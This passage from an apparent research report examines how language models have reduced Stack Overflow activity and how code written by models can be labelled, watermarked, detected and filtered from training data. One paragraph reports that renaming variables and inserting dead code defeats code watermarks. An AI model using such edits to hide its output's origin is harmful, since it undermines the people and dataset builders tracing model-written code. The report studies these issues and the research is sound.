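*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) estimates the effect of ChatGPT by comparing Stack Overflow with four similar sites. Two were programming sites for users in Russia and China, where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT. The other two covered mathematics, which early ChatGPT was bad at. The paper subtracts the change on these sites from the change on Stack Overflow to remove shocks that affected all of them.

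In the six months after ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow had on average 15 per cent fewer posts, counting both questions and answers, than expected from the comparison. The gap grew to about 25 per cent by the end of April 2023. For questions alone, the average fall was 10 per cent, and this estimate is less certain statistically. Experienced users in particular cut back more on answers than on questions.

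Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues consider their 25 per cent estimate a lower bound. Some people in Russia and China reached ChatGPT through VPNs, so the comparison sites probably lost posts too. Any answers that people pasted from ChatGPT into Stack Overflow would also have hidden part of the decline. The team ended the estimate at mid-2023, early in the collapse, because models after that became better at mathematics and more widely available in Russia and China.

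Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, studied Stack Overflow and developer communities on Reddit. According to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, Burtch's team estimated what Stack Overflow's activity would have been without ChatGPT, allowing for seasonal patterns, and found a fall of roughly 20 per cent within 15 weeks. Burtch and colleagues found no such decline on Reddit. Two studies with different methods thus found similar effects on Stack Overflow, which makes the result less likely to be due to a peculiarity of the comparison sites.

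Studies disagree about who stopped posting. Burtch and colleagues found that posting fell sharply among new users. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated that posts fell by only 8 per cent among first-time users, but by about 21 per cent among users with 1 to 100 earlier posts and 15 per cent among those with more than 100. Votes on posts did not change noticeably, so ChatGPT does not seem to have displaced only the weakest posts.

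Later studies disagree about which users are leaving. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) reports on a University of Auckland study of 24,304 contributors, in which the highest-rated users withdrew at an accelerating rate. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) describes a preprint on seven Stack Exchange communities, which found that on the sites where AI answers best, the share of newcomers still active after a year fell by nearly half, while committed regulars hardly changed. Part of the disagreement may come from what each study counts. If newcomers still ask one question but don't return, the number of first posts stays steady while the site loses people who might have become experts.

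### Familiar questions and new combinations

A drop in Stack Overflow questions matters little for training if most of the missing questions repeat old problems. Simin Li and Neha Sharma tested this with about 9.3 million questions posted on the site from 2018 to 2023, in a working paper described by Knowledge at Wharton. They counted a question as novel if its tags (labels that users attach, such as the name of a language or library) had never appeared together before.

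After ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow questions on familiar topics fell by 13.4 per cent, or about 10,669 a month, while novel questions rose by 3.9 per cent, or about 1,672 a month. The total fell by about 9,000 a month. Seven months after the release, novel questions made up 40.9 per cent of all posts, their highest share between 2020 and 2023.

In 2023, people mainly stopped asking about topics that Stack Overflow's archive already covered, and they asked more questions that it might not cover. This is evidence against the simplest version of the claim that the supply of public programming knowledge is shrinking. But a new combination of tags doesn't always mean new knowledge, because someone can ask a routine question about two tools that nobody had mentioned together before.

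The finding is also less applicable to the present because question volume has since fallen. Users asked 969 questions in total in September 2026, fewer than the monthly increase in novel questions that Li and Sharma measured in 2023. The number of novel questions must therefore have fallen steeply since then, even if nearly all questions are now novel.

Measures of difficulty lead to a similar conclusion. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used an AI annotator to classify 54,600 questions, mainly about Python. The share of basic questions fell from about 33 per cent before ChatGPT to 7 per cent three years later, while the share of advanced ones rose from 15 to 54 per cent. If these shares applied to the whole site, the number of advanced questions would still have fallen from about 16,000 a month to about 2,000, because the total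 number of questions fell so much. *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* (2025) also studied the length and difficulty of questions, but only for the first six months after ChatGPT's release.

The losses were largest in areas with the most training data. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posting fell more for languages with more GitHub repositories, and Han and colleagues found that topics with many earlier questions lost share to rarer ones. In well-covered areas, a model may need few new examples. The archive of roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers remains available for training, but it can't cover software that didn't exist when people wrote those answers.

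### What is missing from the training data

The most valuable missing questions are probably those about new software. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026) identified 6,503 tags that first appeared after ChatGPT's release. Some of the fastest-growing older tags named particular versions, such as *next.js13*, *spring-boot-3* and *php-8.2*. People were therefore still using the site to discuss recent releases. But the site gets fewer than a thousand questions a month, so most new tools can get very little coverage.

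A Stack Overflow question about an error, together with its answer, pairs the failure with its cause. For example, the share-price function in the first section fails because it imports *urllib2*. A repository may contain the old function and later the corrected one, but neither file has to include the error message or explain why the developer replaced the module. On Stack Overflow, a question would quote the error and an answer would explain that Python 3 has no *urllib2* module. If a library changes in a similar way in 2026, models may have to learn about it from documentation and repaired code alone.

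As Stack Overflow declines, developers also lose public corrections. KIberblick notes that a comment under an old answer might warn that it stopped working after version 3. The date also shows readers how old the advice is. When an assistant gives the same obsolete advice in a private conversation, the developer may fix the problem without leaving a correction for anyone else. Earlier research found that about half of ChatGPT's answers to Stack Overflow questions contained incorrect information, but it used an early version of ChatGPT.

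A model can learn from Stack Overflow's votes and competing answers which solutions programmers preferred and what the alternatives were. Voting lets people other than the author judge each answer. Voters can still favor a wrong answer, but the less popular answers stay on the page and in the training data. A conversation with an assistant often produces a single solution that only the user sees.

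The number of questions with accepted answers fell from 212,775 to 157,187 after ChatGPT's release, according to *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024). This is a before-and-after comparison, so some of the 26 per cent fall comes from the older trend. In the accumulation model described earlier, fewer human posts reduce the human supply *m*, which raises the model share *s* even if models add no more text than before. None of these studies compared models trained with and without recent posts, so the harm to later models is unknown.

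### Possible replacements

Official documentation covers new software from its first release, and companies increasingly format it for machines to read. According to PPC Land, Google has opened an interface to about 40 million documents and re-indexes them every 24 hours. But documentation mostly explains how software should work. It covers only the failures that its writers anticipated, and it rarely includes several answers that users have tried and ranked.

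Issue trackers, where users report faults to a project's maintainers, are closer to what Stack Overflow provided. They are often public, link a problem to a specific version, and may lead to a tested fix. KIberblick recommends asking questions in GitHub Discussions or a project's own forum for this reason. But a question that involves two projects may not belong to either, and answers are split across projects. Conversations in closed chat groups are even less useful for a public training set.

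Private conversations with assistants probably contain many of the questions that people used to post. Some include the error, several attempted fixes and a final message that one of them worked. As the first section described, a company can train on its logs under certain conditions. Its rivals can't, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues expect this to favour the companies that attracted users first. According to INET Oxford, they describe this as a shift of knowledge from public to private domains. The logs also lack independent review, so a user may thank the assistant, leave and discover the next day that the fix was wrong, without the log recording it.

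Licensing helps laboratories obtain Stack Overflow's existing archive but does little to add new answers. Stack Overflow formed a partnership with OpenAI in 2024 and sells access to its data as Stack Data Licensing. Its bargaining position is weak because the posts carry Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse them if they credit the source and share adaptations on the same terms. Reddit earned $36 million from data licensing in one recent quarter, compared with $549 million from advertising. In the first seven months of 2026, Stack Overflow gained 12,322 questions, about 0.05 per cent of its archive. A buyer therefore pays mainly for old answers, unless the income leads to new ones.

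The company rejects the idea that Stack Overflow is disappearing. In an October 2026 statement quoted by Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), its head of community argued that developers still use the site's knowledge, but increasingly through other tools. In the company's 2026 survey, 64 per cent of respondents visited less often for simple questions, and developers also reported coming to the site to check answers from AI. This is a good argument that the archive is valuable, but developers can use the archive without adding new answers to it.

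Stack Overflow has also built a separate exchange for coding agents. An agent first searches for an existing solution (Stack Overflow, 2026). If it finds none and solves the problem itself, it drafts a post and shows it to its human supervisor before publication. Other agents and developers who try the solution then report whether it worked. *cq exchange*, from Mozilla.ai, is a similar shared store.

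These exchanges could preserve solutions that would otherwise remain in private sessions. Agents supply outside evidence about whether code works if they report the result of running it. If they only judge whether a post looks right, models with similar training may approve the same mistakes. Either way, models write much of the text, so the exchange can replace the lost volume of answers more easily than it can replace the human source. The site's existing users were hostile to the plan, and the announcement had a score of minus 48, according to the blog post *Stack Overflow Built a Platform for AI Agents*.

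### The ban on generated answers

Stack Overflow has banned generated answers on its main site since 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT's release. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (Liu, 2026) recounts that moderators said these answers read well, were often wrong, and arrived faster than volunteers could check them. A volunteer might need much longer to find the error in a generated answer than the seconds it took to post.

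The company and its volunteer moderators soon disagreed about enforcement. In May 2023, the company told moderators across the network to stop relying on AI detectors. In *Stack Overflow Inc. changes policy regarding enforcement of AI-Generated posts*, moderators wrote that, as they understood the rule, they could no longer act on a post just because it seemed to come from a model. Many went on strike from June to August, and protested in their letter, *Moderation Strike*, that generated content was now "de facto allowed on the network". Detectors make mistakes, as the study of GitHub code with DetectCodeGPT showed, but without them a well-written generated answer is hard to identify unless the author admits using a model.

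The ban itself remained, and Stack Exchange added a banner about it to Stack Overflow in January 2024. A copy of Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026) from 29 July 2026 forbids any use of generative AI when posting, even to reword an answer that a person wrote. Stack Exchange has been more flexible on its other sites. DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers* describes a trial there, run with moderators' consent, in which generated answers stayed hidden until users had checked and edited them.

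None of this shows how many generated answers escaped the ban. Liu provides indirect evidence from 3.8 million answers on 170 sister sites of Stack Overflow. In 2023, words that models overuse, such as "crucial" and "furthermore", rose about 14 per cent above their earlier trend. They rose by about 29 per cent relative to ordinary words of similar frequency on the third of sites where users had edited answers least before ChatGPT, but didn't rise on the most edited third.

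The pattern also appeared in answers that nobody had edited, so editors did not create it by removing these words. Sites with more editing may have had fewer people using ChatGPT, or users may have picked up its vocabulary. Many of these sites had announced their own bans, but Liu had no record of which ones or when, so could not estimate the bans' effect.

Deletions are a poor measure of enforcement. Of the 3.55 million answers that Liu could match, only 4,663 disappeared between September 2023 and April 2024. Among answers posted on code-heavy sites after ChatGPT's release, the deleted ones used the marker words at nearly twice the rate of those that remained. This suggests that some deletions removed generated text, but answers that moderators deleted before September 2023 are missing from both copies of the data.

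Researchers who need human writing still rely on Stack Overflow's ban on AI-generated content. Han and colleagues treated questions posted after ChatGPT's release as a proxy for human work, though they acknowledged that enforcement was imperfect. A training set built on the same assumption would include an unknown number of model-written answers posted under human users' names.

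## Recording which code a model wrote

Stack Overflow moderators and researchers who study GitHub have to judge from the finished text whether a model wrote it. An editor or coding agent can log exactly which lines came from the model, because it handles the model's output before anyone changes it. Such a log is one form of provenance, a record of who or what wrote a piece of code, when, and with which tool. It removes the need to guess, but only if it survives until a crawler downloads the code.

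### Labels on commits and projects

The simplest label is the co-author line that an agent adds to a commit message. It applies to the whole commit, so it doesn't show which lines of code the agent wrote. The developer can delete it, and Git doesn't check whether it is true.

The wording of such labels can also change. Khosravani and Mockus searched their December 2024 snapshot for "Generated by Replit", a phrase the coding service Replit adds to its commits, and found 385,668 matching commits. The same search of the October 2025 snapshot found only four, while a revised pattern found 312,705.

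Some agents commit from their own accounts. GitHub Copilot's coding agent made 1,127,201 commits this way in the October 2025 snapshot. This label is harder to lose by accident, since every commit has an author field, but it exists only if the provider gives the agent its own account. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* found 29 tools that left a recognisable login, email address, author name or co-author line. There is no common format, so anyone looking for these commits has to maintain rules for each tool.

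A configuration file contains a developer's instructions to an agent. It shows that someone prepared to use the agent on a project, but not which code the agent wrote, if any. Of the projects with a configuration file for Claude, 63.6 per cent also had commits with visible traces of Claude.

### Per-line records and signed builds

A per-line record is much more precise. Git AI, an open-source add-on for Git, keeps such records. The coding agent reports each edit to the add-on, which stores the affected lines and the name of the model. When the developer commits the code, the add-on saves this information in a Git note, a piece of text attached to the commit but stored separately from its message.

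Using Git notes to record which code a model wrote requires cooperation from the agent's maker, the developer and the site that hosts the code. Git does not upload notes by default, so they can stay on the developer's computer unless a tool sends them. Each note also refers to one commit. If someone rewrites the history, the new commits have new identifiers, and a tool has to transfer the notes to them.

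Signed build records cover a later step, when a build service turns source code into an installable package. The service can sign a statement that links the package to a specific commit and a set of build instructions, in a format defined by SLSA, a widely used specification for software supply chains. Users can then check that nobody has swapped or altered the package. The signature does not show who wrote the source code, however, and a package made entirely of unlabelled model output can have a valid one. To find out who wrote the code, users can only follow the record back to the commit, which may or may not have a label.

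### What happens to the records of one commit

Suppose a coding agent writes the share-price function *fetch_stock* from the first section, adds a comment above it naming the model, and commits it with a co-author line. The project has a configuration file for the agent, and the editor keeps a per-line record. In a second commit, the developer replaces the obsolete *urllib2* import by hand.

The maintainer squashes the two commits into one. The co-author line survives only if the new message includes it, and it then also covers the line the developer fixed. Later, someone runs a formatter on the project, changing quotation marks and splitting long lines. Git's *blame* command, which finds the last commit that changed each line, now shows the formatting commit for those lines unless the user tells it to skip that commit. Finally, a stranger copies the function into another project.

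| Record | After squashing | After reformatting | After copying the function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-author line | Kept only if the new message includes it | Still in the history, but harder to connect to the lines | Lost |
| Agent's own account | Lost if a person becomes the author | Still in the history, but harder to connect to the lines | Lost |
| Configuration file | Kept | Kept | Lost |
| Per-line record | Lost unless a tool transfers it | Can point to the wrong lines unless a tool updates it | Lost |
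| Comment in the code | Kept | Kept | Kept if the stranger copies it too |
| Watermark in the code | Kept | Weakened | Kept, but hard to detect in a short function |

The signed build record is missing from the table because it never identified the model.

Even without these changes, most of the records would not reach a dataset such as The Stack v3. Its crawler downloaded the current files without their history, which contains the co-author line, the agent's account and the Git note. The Stack v3 also leaves out configuration files written as ordinary text, because it includes only source code and notebooks. Only the comment and the watermark are part of the code. The other records could help only if dataset builders collected them separately and matched them to the files.

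### How a watermark works

A watermark is a statistical pattern in the model's choice of words. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the best-known scheme for language models in 2023. It has four steps:

1. Before the model writes a token, the software combines a secret key with the preceding token and uses the result to pick a random subset of the vocabulary, for example half of it. These are the "green" tokens. The subset changes at every step.
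2. The software adds a small bonus to the score of every green token.
3. The model draws its next token from the adjusted probabilities, so it chooses green tokens more often than usual.
4. A detector with the same key later reconstructs the green subset at each position and counts how many tokens are green.

If the green subset is half of the vocabulary, about half of the tokens in unmarked text are green by chance. With G green tokens out of T, the detector calculates

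z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

which is the excess of green tokens measured in standard deviations. Unmarked text exceeds z = 4 about once in 30,000 cases, so a higher score is strong evidence of the watermark.

Code leaves less room for this than prose because the syntax determines many of the tokens. After *for i in*, a Python programmer has a few options, but a function's first line has to end with a colon. If the bonus multiplies a green token's odds by 7.4, and two variable names are equally likely but only one is green, the model picks the green one 88 per cent of the time. But if the colon has a probability of 99.9 per cent and is not green, the model still picks it 99.3 per cent of the time. A much larger bonus could force a green token into that position, but the program would not run.

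The next table uses invented numbers to compare the average z for prose and code. In the prose, the model chooses freely at every token and picks a green one 75 per cent of the time. In the code, syntax and context force 80 per cent of the tokens, which are green only by chance.

| Length in tokens | Prose | Code, all tokens counted | Code, only free tokens counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 7.1 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
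| 500 | 11.2 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| 1,600 | 20.0 | 4.0 | 8.9 |

A function of 20 lines has roughly 200 tokens, so a detector that counts every token would usually miss a watermark in it. The last column corresponds to SWEET, a code watermarking method that Taehyun Lee and colleagues proposed in *Who Wrote this Code?* (2024). SWEET marks only the positions where the model is uncertain, and its detector counts only those. This makes the watermark easier to detect and harms the code less. But the detector has to run a language model over the code to find those positions, which would take a lot of compute for a corpus of trillions of tokens.

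The free choices in a program are mostly names, comments and layout, which developers and formatters can change without affecting what the program does. In *Is the Watermarking of LLM-Generated Code Robust?* (2024), Tarun Suresh and colleagues automatically renamed variables, inserted code that has no effect and made similar changes to watermarked Python programs. In many cases, the detectors then recognised fewer than half of the watermarked programs. These changes were deliberate attempts to remove the watermark, but ordinary editing includes some of them.

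Watermarking also works only if the model's provider cooperates. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave out the bonus. Dataset builders would need access to a detector for every provider's watermark, and a provider that published its key would make its watermark easier to remove or forge.

### The Linux kernel's disclosure rule

The Linux kernel tried a disclosure label in 2026 and then abandoned it. The developer Sasha Levin had pushed for a written policy at a meeting of kernel maintainers in late 2025. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the maintainers agreed that a human must be accountable for every patch and that contributors should disclose their tools. The resulting document shipped with Linux 7.0 and called for an "Assisted-by" line in the commit message, naming the agent and model version.

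By July, several maintainers wanted to change or drop the rule. Jeff Layton argued that not everyone followed it, that it gave AI companies free advertising, and that nobody had explained what the information was for (quoted in Pinchart, 2026). Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior maintainer, objected in the same discussion on the kernel's mailing list that he already found the tag useful for many patches.

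The first result was a compromise that shortened the label to "Assisted-by: LLM". Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* asked other maintainers to comment on the change and mentioned that at least one of them was removing the tags before accepting patches. By September, the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* page had the shorter label. It no longer identified the model, so readers could not use it to tell whether one company's models were spreading a particular mistake.

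At their summit in Prague on 8 October 2026, the maintainers decided to drop the tag altogether, as Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) reports. Levin, who proposed the change, counted the tag on about 10 per cent of the 18,533 commits in Linux 7.3 up to its seventh release candidate, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). The maintainers believed that developers used AI far more widely than that. Some contributors didn't know about the rule, and others ignored it on purpose. Kroah-Hartman now supported removing the tag. Pinchart still wanted clear expectations, even if some people would not meet them.

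The rule had disappeared from the Linux kernel documentation by 5 November. AI agents still must not add a "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code, and the person who submits a patch remains responsible for all of it.

The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* still ask contributors to explain which tools they used, which parts of the patch the tools affected and, for code from a few short prompts, what the prompts were. Linuxiac reports that the October proposal left these guidelines unchanged. The guidelines mention both the commit message and the cover letter, the email that introduces a series of patches. But a report from the summit, quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), describes agreement that the information should go in the cover letter and did not need to be in the commit message. This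 is enough for a reviewer, but the cover letter usually stays in the mailing list's archive, so someone who downloads the repository won't have it.

LPAR, a critical blog, objects that nobody will be able to tell whether a later defect came from model-written code. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, reports that the project now runs several advanced models on each patch. Without labels, it will also be hard to find out whether these models miss more mistakes in code written by similar models.

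LPAR also argues that unlabelled code could make the kernel's licence unenforceable in the United States, where the Copyright Office asks applicants to identify AI-generated parts of a work. This claim goes further than the guidance LPAR quotes, which concerns applications for registration and lets people claim copyright in their own contributions. Still, the copyright concern is a practical reason to keep records, unrelated to training data.

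### Rules in other projects

Posch writes, without giving figures, that most open-source projects have banned or heavily restricted contributions from language models because of poor quality and concerns about copyright and licences. The Linux distribution Gentoo banned AI-generated contributions in April 2024, and QEMU, which emulates computer hardware, adopted a similar rule in June 2025. Fedora, another Linux distribution, instead approved a policy in October 2025 that allows AI assistance but expects contributors to disclose significant use.

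A ban on generated code can keep some of it out of a project, but it doesn't record which code a model wrote. Contributors who break the ban have reason to hide it, and a dataset builder who trusts the ban will mistake any generated code that gets through for human work. A disclosure rule at least lets honest contributors label their code.

### Source code and the EU's marking duty

Governments could require providers to mark model output. Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way and make them detectable as AI-generated. The European Commission published guidelines on this article on 20 July 2026, and the article became applicable on 2 August (William Fry, *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published*, 2026).

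Source code is a form of text, but according to the European Commission, the guidelines exclude it from the marking duty. The law firm William Fry says this is because code is a technical output, not content for people that could mislead them. In the firm's reading, which may predate the final guidelines, the exclusion probably also covers comments inside the code, but separate documentation and explanations would still need a mark. If an assistant writes *fetch_stock* and explains it in three paragraphs, only the explanation would need one.

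The guidelines are not binding, according to Stephenson Harwood, another law firm, but they are meant to shape how national authorities enforce the Act. Courts could still interpret the article differently.

The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act doesn't fill this gap. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) covers audio, image, video and text in its section for providers, and its commitments follow the scope and exceptions of the legal duty. A provider can therefore follow the code of practice without marking any source code.

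The provisions on text show how a duty for source code might work. Most kinds of content need both signed metadata and a watermark, but plain text needs only a watermark because it can't carry metadata. Very short texts are exempt. For plain text of more than 200 tokens, providers may restrict access to the detector to verified experts, but they must add a watermark even though it may be less reliable than in very long text. The watermark would be weaker still in a function of the same length, for the reasons given above. Requiring coding agents to label their commits would probably identify more code, although it would miss code that people paste from a chat.

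### Incentives, mixed authorship and old code

People have little reason to label their code honestly if the label counts against them. The kernel's guidelines allow maintainers to reject tool-generated contributions, ask for extra tests or review them later than human work. These measures may be a sensible use of scarce reviewing time, but they favor contributors who don't disclose that they used a tool.

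Partial labelling also makes the absence of a label hard to interpret. Suppose that developers used models for half of a project's commits, but only 10 per cent of all commits have a label. About 44 per cent of the unlabelled commits would then contain model-written code. Researchers can use the labelled commits as examples of model output, but they cannot rely on the rest as a sample of human work. The two groups may also differ in quality, because developers who follow a disclosure rule may be more careful in general.

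Automatic labels reduce this problem because developers have to act to remove them. Projects could also keep a record for research and training that reviewers don't see by default, but this wouldn't help maintainers who want to know how a patch was written.

A yes-or-no label also does not fit much of the code that people and models write together. In the kernel discussion, one developer asked how much assistance required the tag, and contrasted a patch generated from a single prompt with one that the contributor had reviewed carefully. Khosravani and Mockus met the same problem when they checked their data by hand, and separated commits that an agent had written from human commits that only named an agent as co-author.

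More detailed labels can help by showing what a model contributed. Konstantin Ryabitsev, who replied to Corbet's request, had instructed his agent to record the kind of help it gave, such as design, code or tests. With these labels, a model that wrote only the tests would not count as the author of the function. Jori Koolstra, quoted in Stoakes (2026), similarly argued that the important information was what a model had done, not that someone had used one.

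Per-line records come closest to what measuring the model share *s* requires, but they still need a rule for lines that both a person and a model have changed. Even a complete record would cover only the code that models wrote, as *s* does, and would leave out their other influences on the corpus.

Finally, labelling new code does not identify model output in code that is already public. If every developer began to label model output today and the corpus grew by 25 per cent a year, code from before the change would still make up 80 per cent of the corpus after one year and 41 per cent after four. Archive dates help with the oldest code, since code saved before 2021 almost certainly contains no output from modern code models. For code published between 2021 and the start of reliable labelling, researchers would still depend on incomplete traces and on classifiers.

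## Choosing and filtering training data

Most public code has no reliable record of its author, so dataset builders have to choose training data using dates, the code itself and whatever tests they can run. They can rely on old code, reserve part of the training set for it, remove files that look model-written, favour code that passes tests, or keep everything and label what they can. Each option reduces some effects of the feedback loop but has drawbacks.

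### What builders document

The Stack v2 is based on the Software Heritage archive as of 6 September 2023. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes filters that removed automatically generated files, pull requests opened by bots and comments written by bots. Like the filters for The Stack v3, these do not remove code that a developer accepted from an assistant. The team also dropped pull requests that maintainers had not approved or merged, which is a weak check on whether maintainers accepted the code.

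The team used a language model to help select some of the human-written text. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, rated 20,000 pairs of Stack Overflow questions and answers. The team then trained a classifier with the best-rated pairs as good examples and used it to remove questions with poorly matching answers.

Deduplication rules can also favour older or newer code. The Stack v2 and v3 both choose among near-duplicates by repository popularity first. To break ties, v2 kept the one with the latest commit, while v3 prefers permissively licensed code and then the oldest repository. This makes v3 slightly more likely to keep a human original rather than a recent copy that a model has edited.

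Hugging Face also publishes an unfiltered version of The Stack v3 for builders who want to apply their own rules. It keeps all near-duplicates and includes file dates and the identifier of the commit that the crawler downloaded. A builder could use this identifier to look up a project's history on GitHub and recover some of the co-author lines that the dataset leaves out. Hugging Face warns that the file dates are only as accurate as GitHub's metadata.

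Other open datasets reuse the earlier versions of The Stack. *Common Corpus* (2025) takes its 283 billion tokens of code from the first two versions, and *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) takes code from the second, so this code dates from 2023 or earlier. *Code2Doc* (2025), a collection of functions with their documentation, does screen for AI-generated documentation, using simple rules.

Commercial laboratories disclose much less. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve generated code, found no stated training cutoff for models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai or Moonshot in the sources it examined. Other companies give dates, sometimes one for each training phase. For example, the pretraining data for Nemotron 3 Ultra run to September 2025 and its later training data to May 2026. Outsiders cannot tell from a cutoff date whether a laboratory filtered out model-written code. They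 can check only if they have the data, as they do for the open model Olmo 3.

### Archives from before code models

The best evidence that people wrote a piece of code is its presence in an old archive. *Growth and Duplication of Public Source Code over Time* (2019) used a copy of Software Heritage from 13 February 2018, more than three years before GitHub released a preview of Copilot. The copy contained 3.98 billion distinct files. The date of an archive copy is stronger evidence than the date on a commit, because Git lets developers set commit dates.

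Builders could use such an archive to identify human-written files in a newer crawl. The Stack v3 identifies each file by a hash, a short string calculated from its contents. If the same contents are in the 2018 archive, no modern code model wrote them. This works only for files that nobody has changed since.

Training only on the archive would break the loop, but the model would have no training data on later libraries and language versions. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* makes this point about snapshots as recent as 2023. The 2018 copy also has only about 15 per cent of the 26 billion files that Software Heritage reports in a later presentation.

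A 2023 snapshot is a poor choice for excluding model output, because by September 2023 developers had been using Copilot for more than two years. The Stack v2 probably contains far less model-written code than The Stack v3, but its date does not guarantee that a person wrote any particular file.

### A guaranteed share of human code

A builder can instead combine the archive with a current crawl. If half of the training data comes from the archive and models wrote 30 per cent of the other half, the overall model share, s, is 15 per cent. The most the loop can multiply a model's calibration error, 1/(1−s), then falls from 1.43 for the crawl alone to 1.18.

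This calculation treats old human code as a sample of what people write now. Suppose 40 per cent of human function names used a particular style when the archive was made and 50 per cent do today. In the combined dataset, the human rate would be about 44 per cent. The archive would therefore move the model about six points away from current practice, more than the two-point calibration error in the earlier naming example.

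There may also be too little old code for a large training run. The training set of the original Stack, from 2022, has about 200 billion tokens. Filling half of a training run as large as The Stack v3, which has 4.9 trillion tokens, would take about twelve passes over that set. Lozhkov and colleagues limited their models to five passes over the data.

A smaller reserve can still be useful if the builder chooses it well. In the image experiment described earlier, real examples chosen to protect rare classes worked better than a larger, evenly spread set. For code, the equivalent reserve would contain rare languages, unusual designs and little-used libraries. But it would need new human code from time to time, which requires provenance records that few projects keep.

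### How well detectors work on new and edited code

Detectors can now recognise whole files from models they were not trained on, but they still miss much of the code that people and models write together. In *From Tokens to Files*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on output from four recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. They set it to flag 1 per cent of human files as AI-written and measured its performance with macro F1, which weights the human and AI classes equally and has a maximum of 100.

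The detector scored about 91 on complete files from four other models, about 63 on human files that a model had refactored, and about 50 on human files in which a model had filled gaps. Labelling every file as human would have scored between 33 and 40. The detector caught an average of 48 per cent of files across six kinds of model involvement, and wrongly flagged less than 1 per cent of 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022.

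Detectors of machine-written code do worse on languages and kinds of program they weren't trained on. Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026), in *AICD Bench*, trained detectors on contest-style programs in Python, Java and C++. The detectors' average macro F1 was 63 on similar programs in those languages, 42 on similar programs in other languages, and 20 on research code and general software in the original languages. Chauhan and Nur (2026), in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, did better in a competition with a similar change of languages and domains. Their detector scored 84.5, down from 99.3 on familiar data. It caught 94 per cent of the machine-written code but also flagged 24 per cent of the human code as machine-written.

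Commit messages can also help identify agents' work. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, removed agents' signatures from 7.8 million commits and tested whether detectors could still recognise agent work. Given one agent commit and one human commit, the best detector rated the agent commit as more likely to be an agent's 86 per cent of the time. But agents made only 5.9 per cent of the commits in the test, so about two thirds of the commits it flagged were labelled human. Some of those may have been unsigned agent work.

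Most of the signal came from the commit message and the size of the change. A typical Claude Code commit message had 73 words, compared with 10 for a human one. A ranking based only on the code change was right 72 per cent of the time. A crawl without commit history, such as The Stack v3, therefore lacks the more useful evidence.

Detectors also go out of date. Horikawa and colleagues trained a detector based on word frequencies without Claude Code's commits, and it was barely better than guessing at recognising them. On the same ranking test, accuracy for Copilot's commits fell from 83 to 61 per cent within ten months as fewer of them followed a standard template.

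### What a filter does to the model share

Suppose models wrote 30 per cent of a new crawl, and a detector catches 90 per cent of their code but wrongly flags 5 per cent of human code. Removing the flagged code from 100 units leaves 3 units of model code and 66.5 of human code. The models' share, s, falls to 3/69.5, or 4.3 per cent, and the factor 1/(1−s) falls from 1.43 to 1.05.

The table repeats this calculation with other error rates. The row for bot accounts uses 3.3 per cent, the share of Claude Code's commits that Khosravani and Mockus could find through its account alone.

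| Filter | Model code caught | Human code discarded | Model share left | 1/(1−s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 30% | 1.43 |
| Bot accounts only | 3.3% | 0% | 29.3% | 1.41 |
| Detector of Xu and colleagues, average over six kinds of file | 48.4% | 1% | 18.3% | 1.22 |
| Detector in the example | 90% | 5% | 4.3% | 1.05 |
| Detector of Chauhan and Nur, new languages and domains | 93.8% | 24% | 3.4% | 1.03 |

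The last filter leaves the lowest model share but discards almost a quarter of the human code. Removing bot accounts hardly changes anything. With a calibration error of two percentage points, the detector in the example would reduce the long-run limit on the error from 2.9 to 2.1 points. The benefit would be larger for features on which models have larger errors.

The calculation assumes that each file is written by either a human or a model, that nobody imitates models, and that the detector's error rates are the same in every collection. It also assumes that the code the detector misses has the same calibration error as the code it catches, although missed code probably looks more human. The long-run factor applies only if every laboratory whose models write public code uses a similar filter. A laboratory that filters alone would still train on some drifted output from its competitors'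 models.

The example also assumes that the 5 per cent of human code the filter discards is typical. Orel and colleagues found human programs that every detector flagged. These programs had no obvious signs of a model's style but were unlike the human code in the training data. If a rare style makes up 10 per cent of human code, and the detector flags 24 per cent of the code in that style but only 3 per cent of the rest, that style falls to about 8 per cent of the human code that remains. Such a filter would remove some of the variety that builders want human code to provide.

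### Weighting code by test results

Builders can also ignore authorship and favour code that works. They would install each project, run its tests and show the model more of the code that passes. *State-of-the-art Small Language Coder Model* (2025) describes a simpler version, in which the builders parsed code and ran some of it to remove files that were malformed or would not execute. Running *fetch_stock* would reveal its obsolete import.

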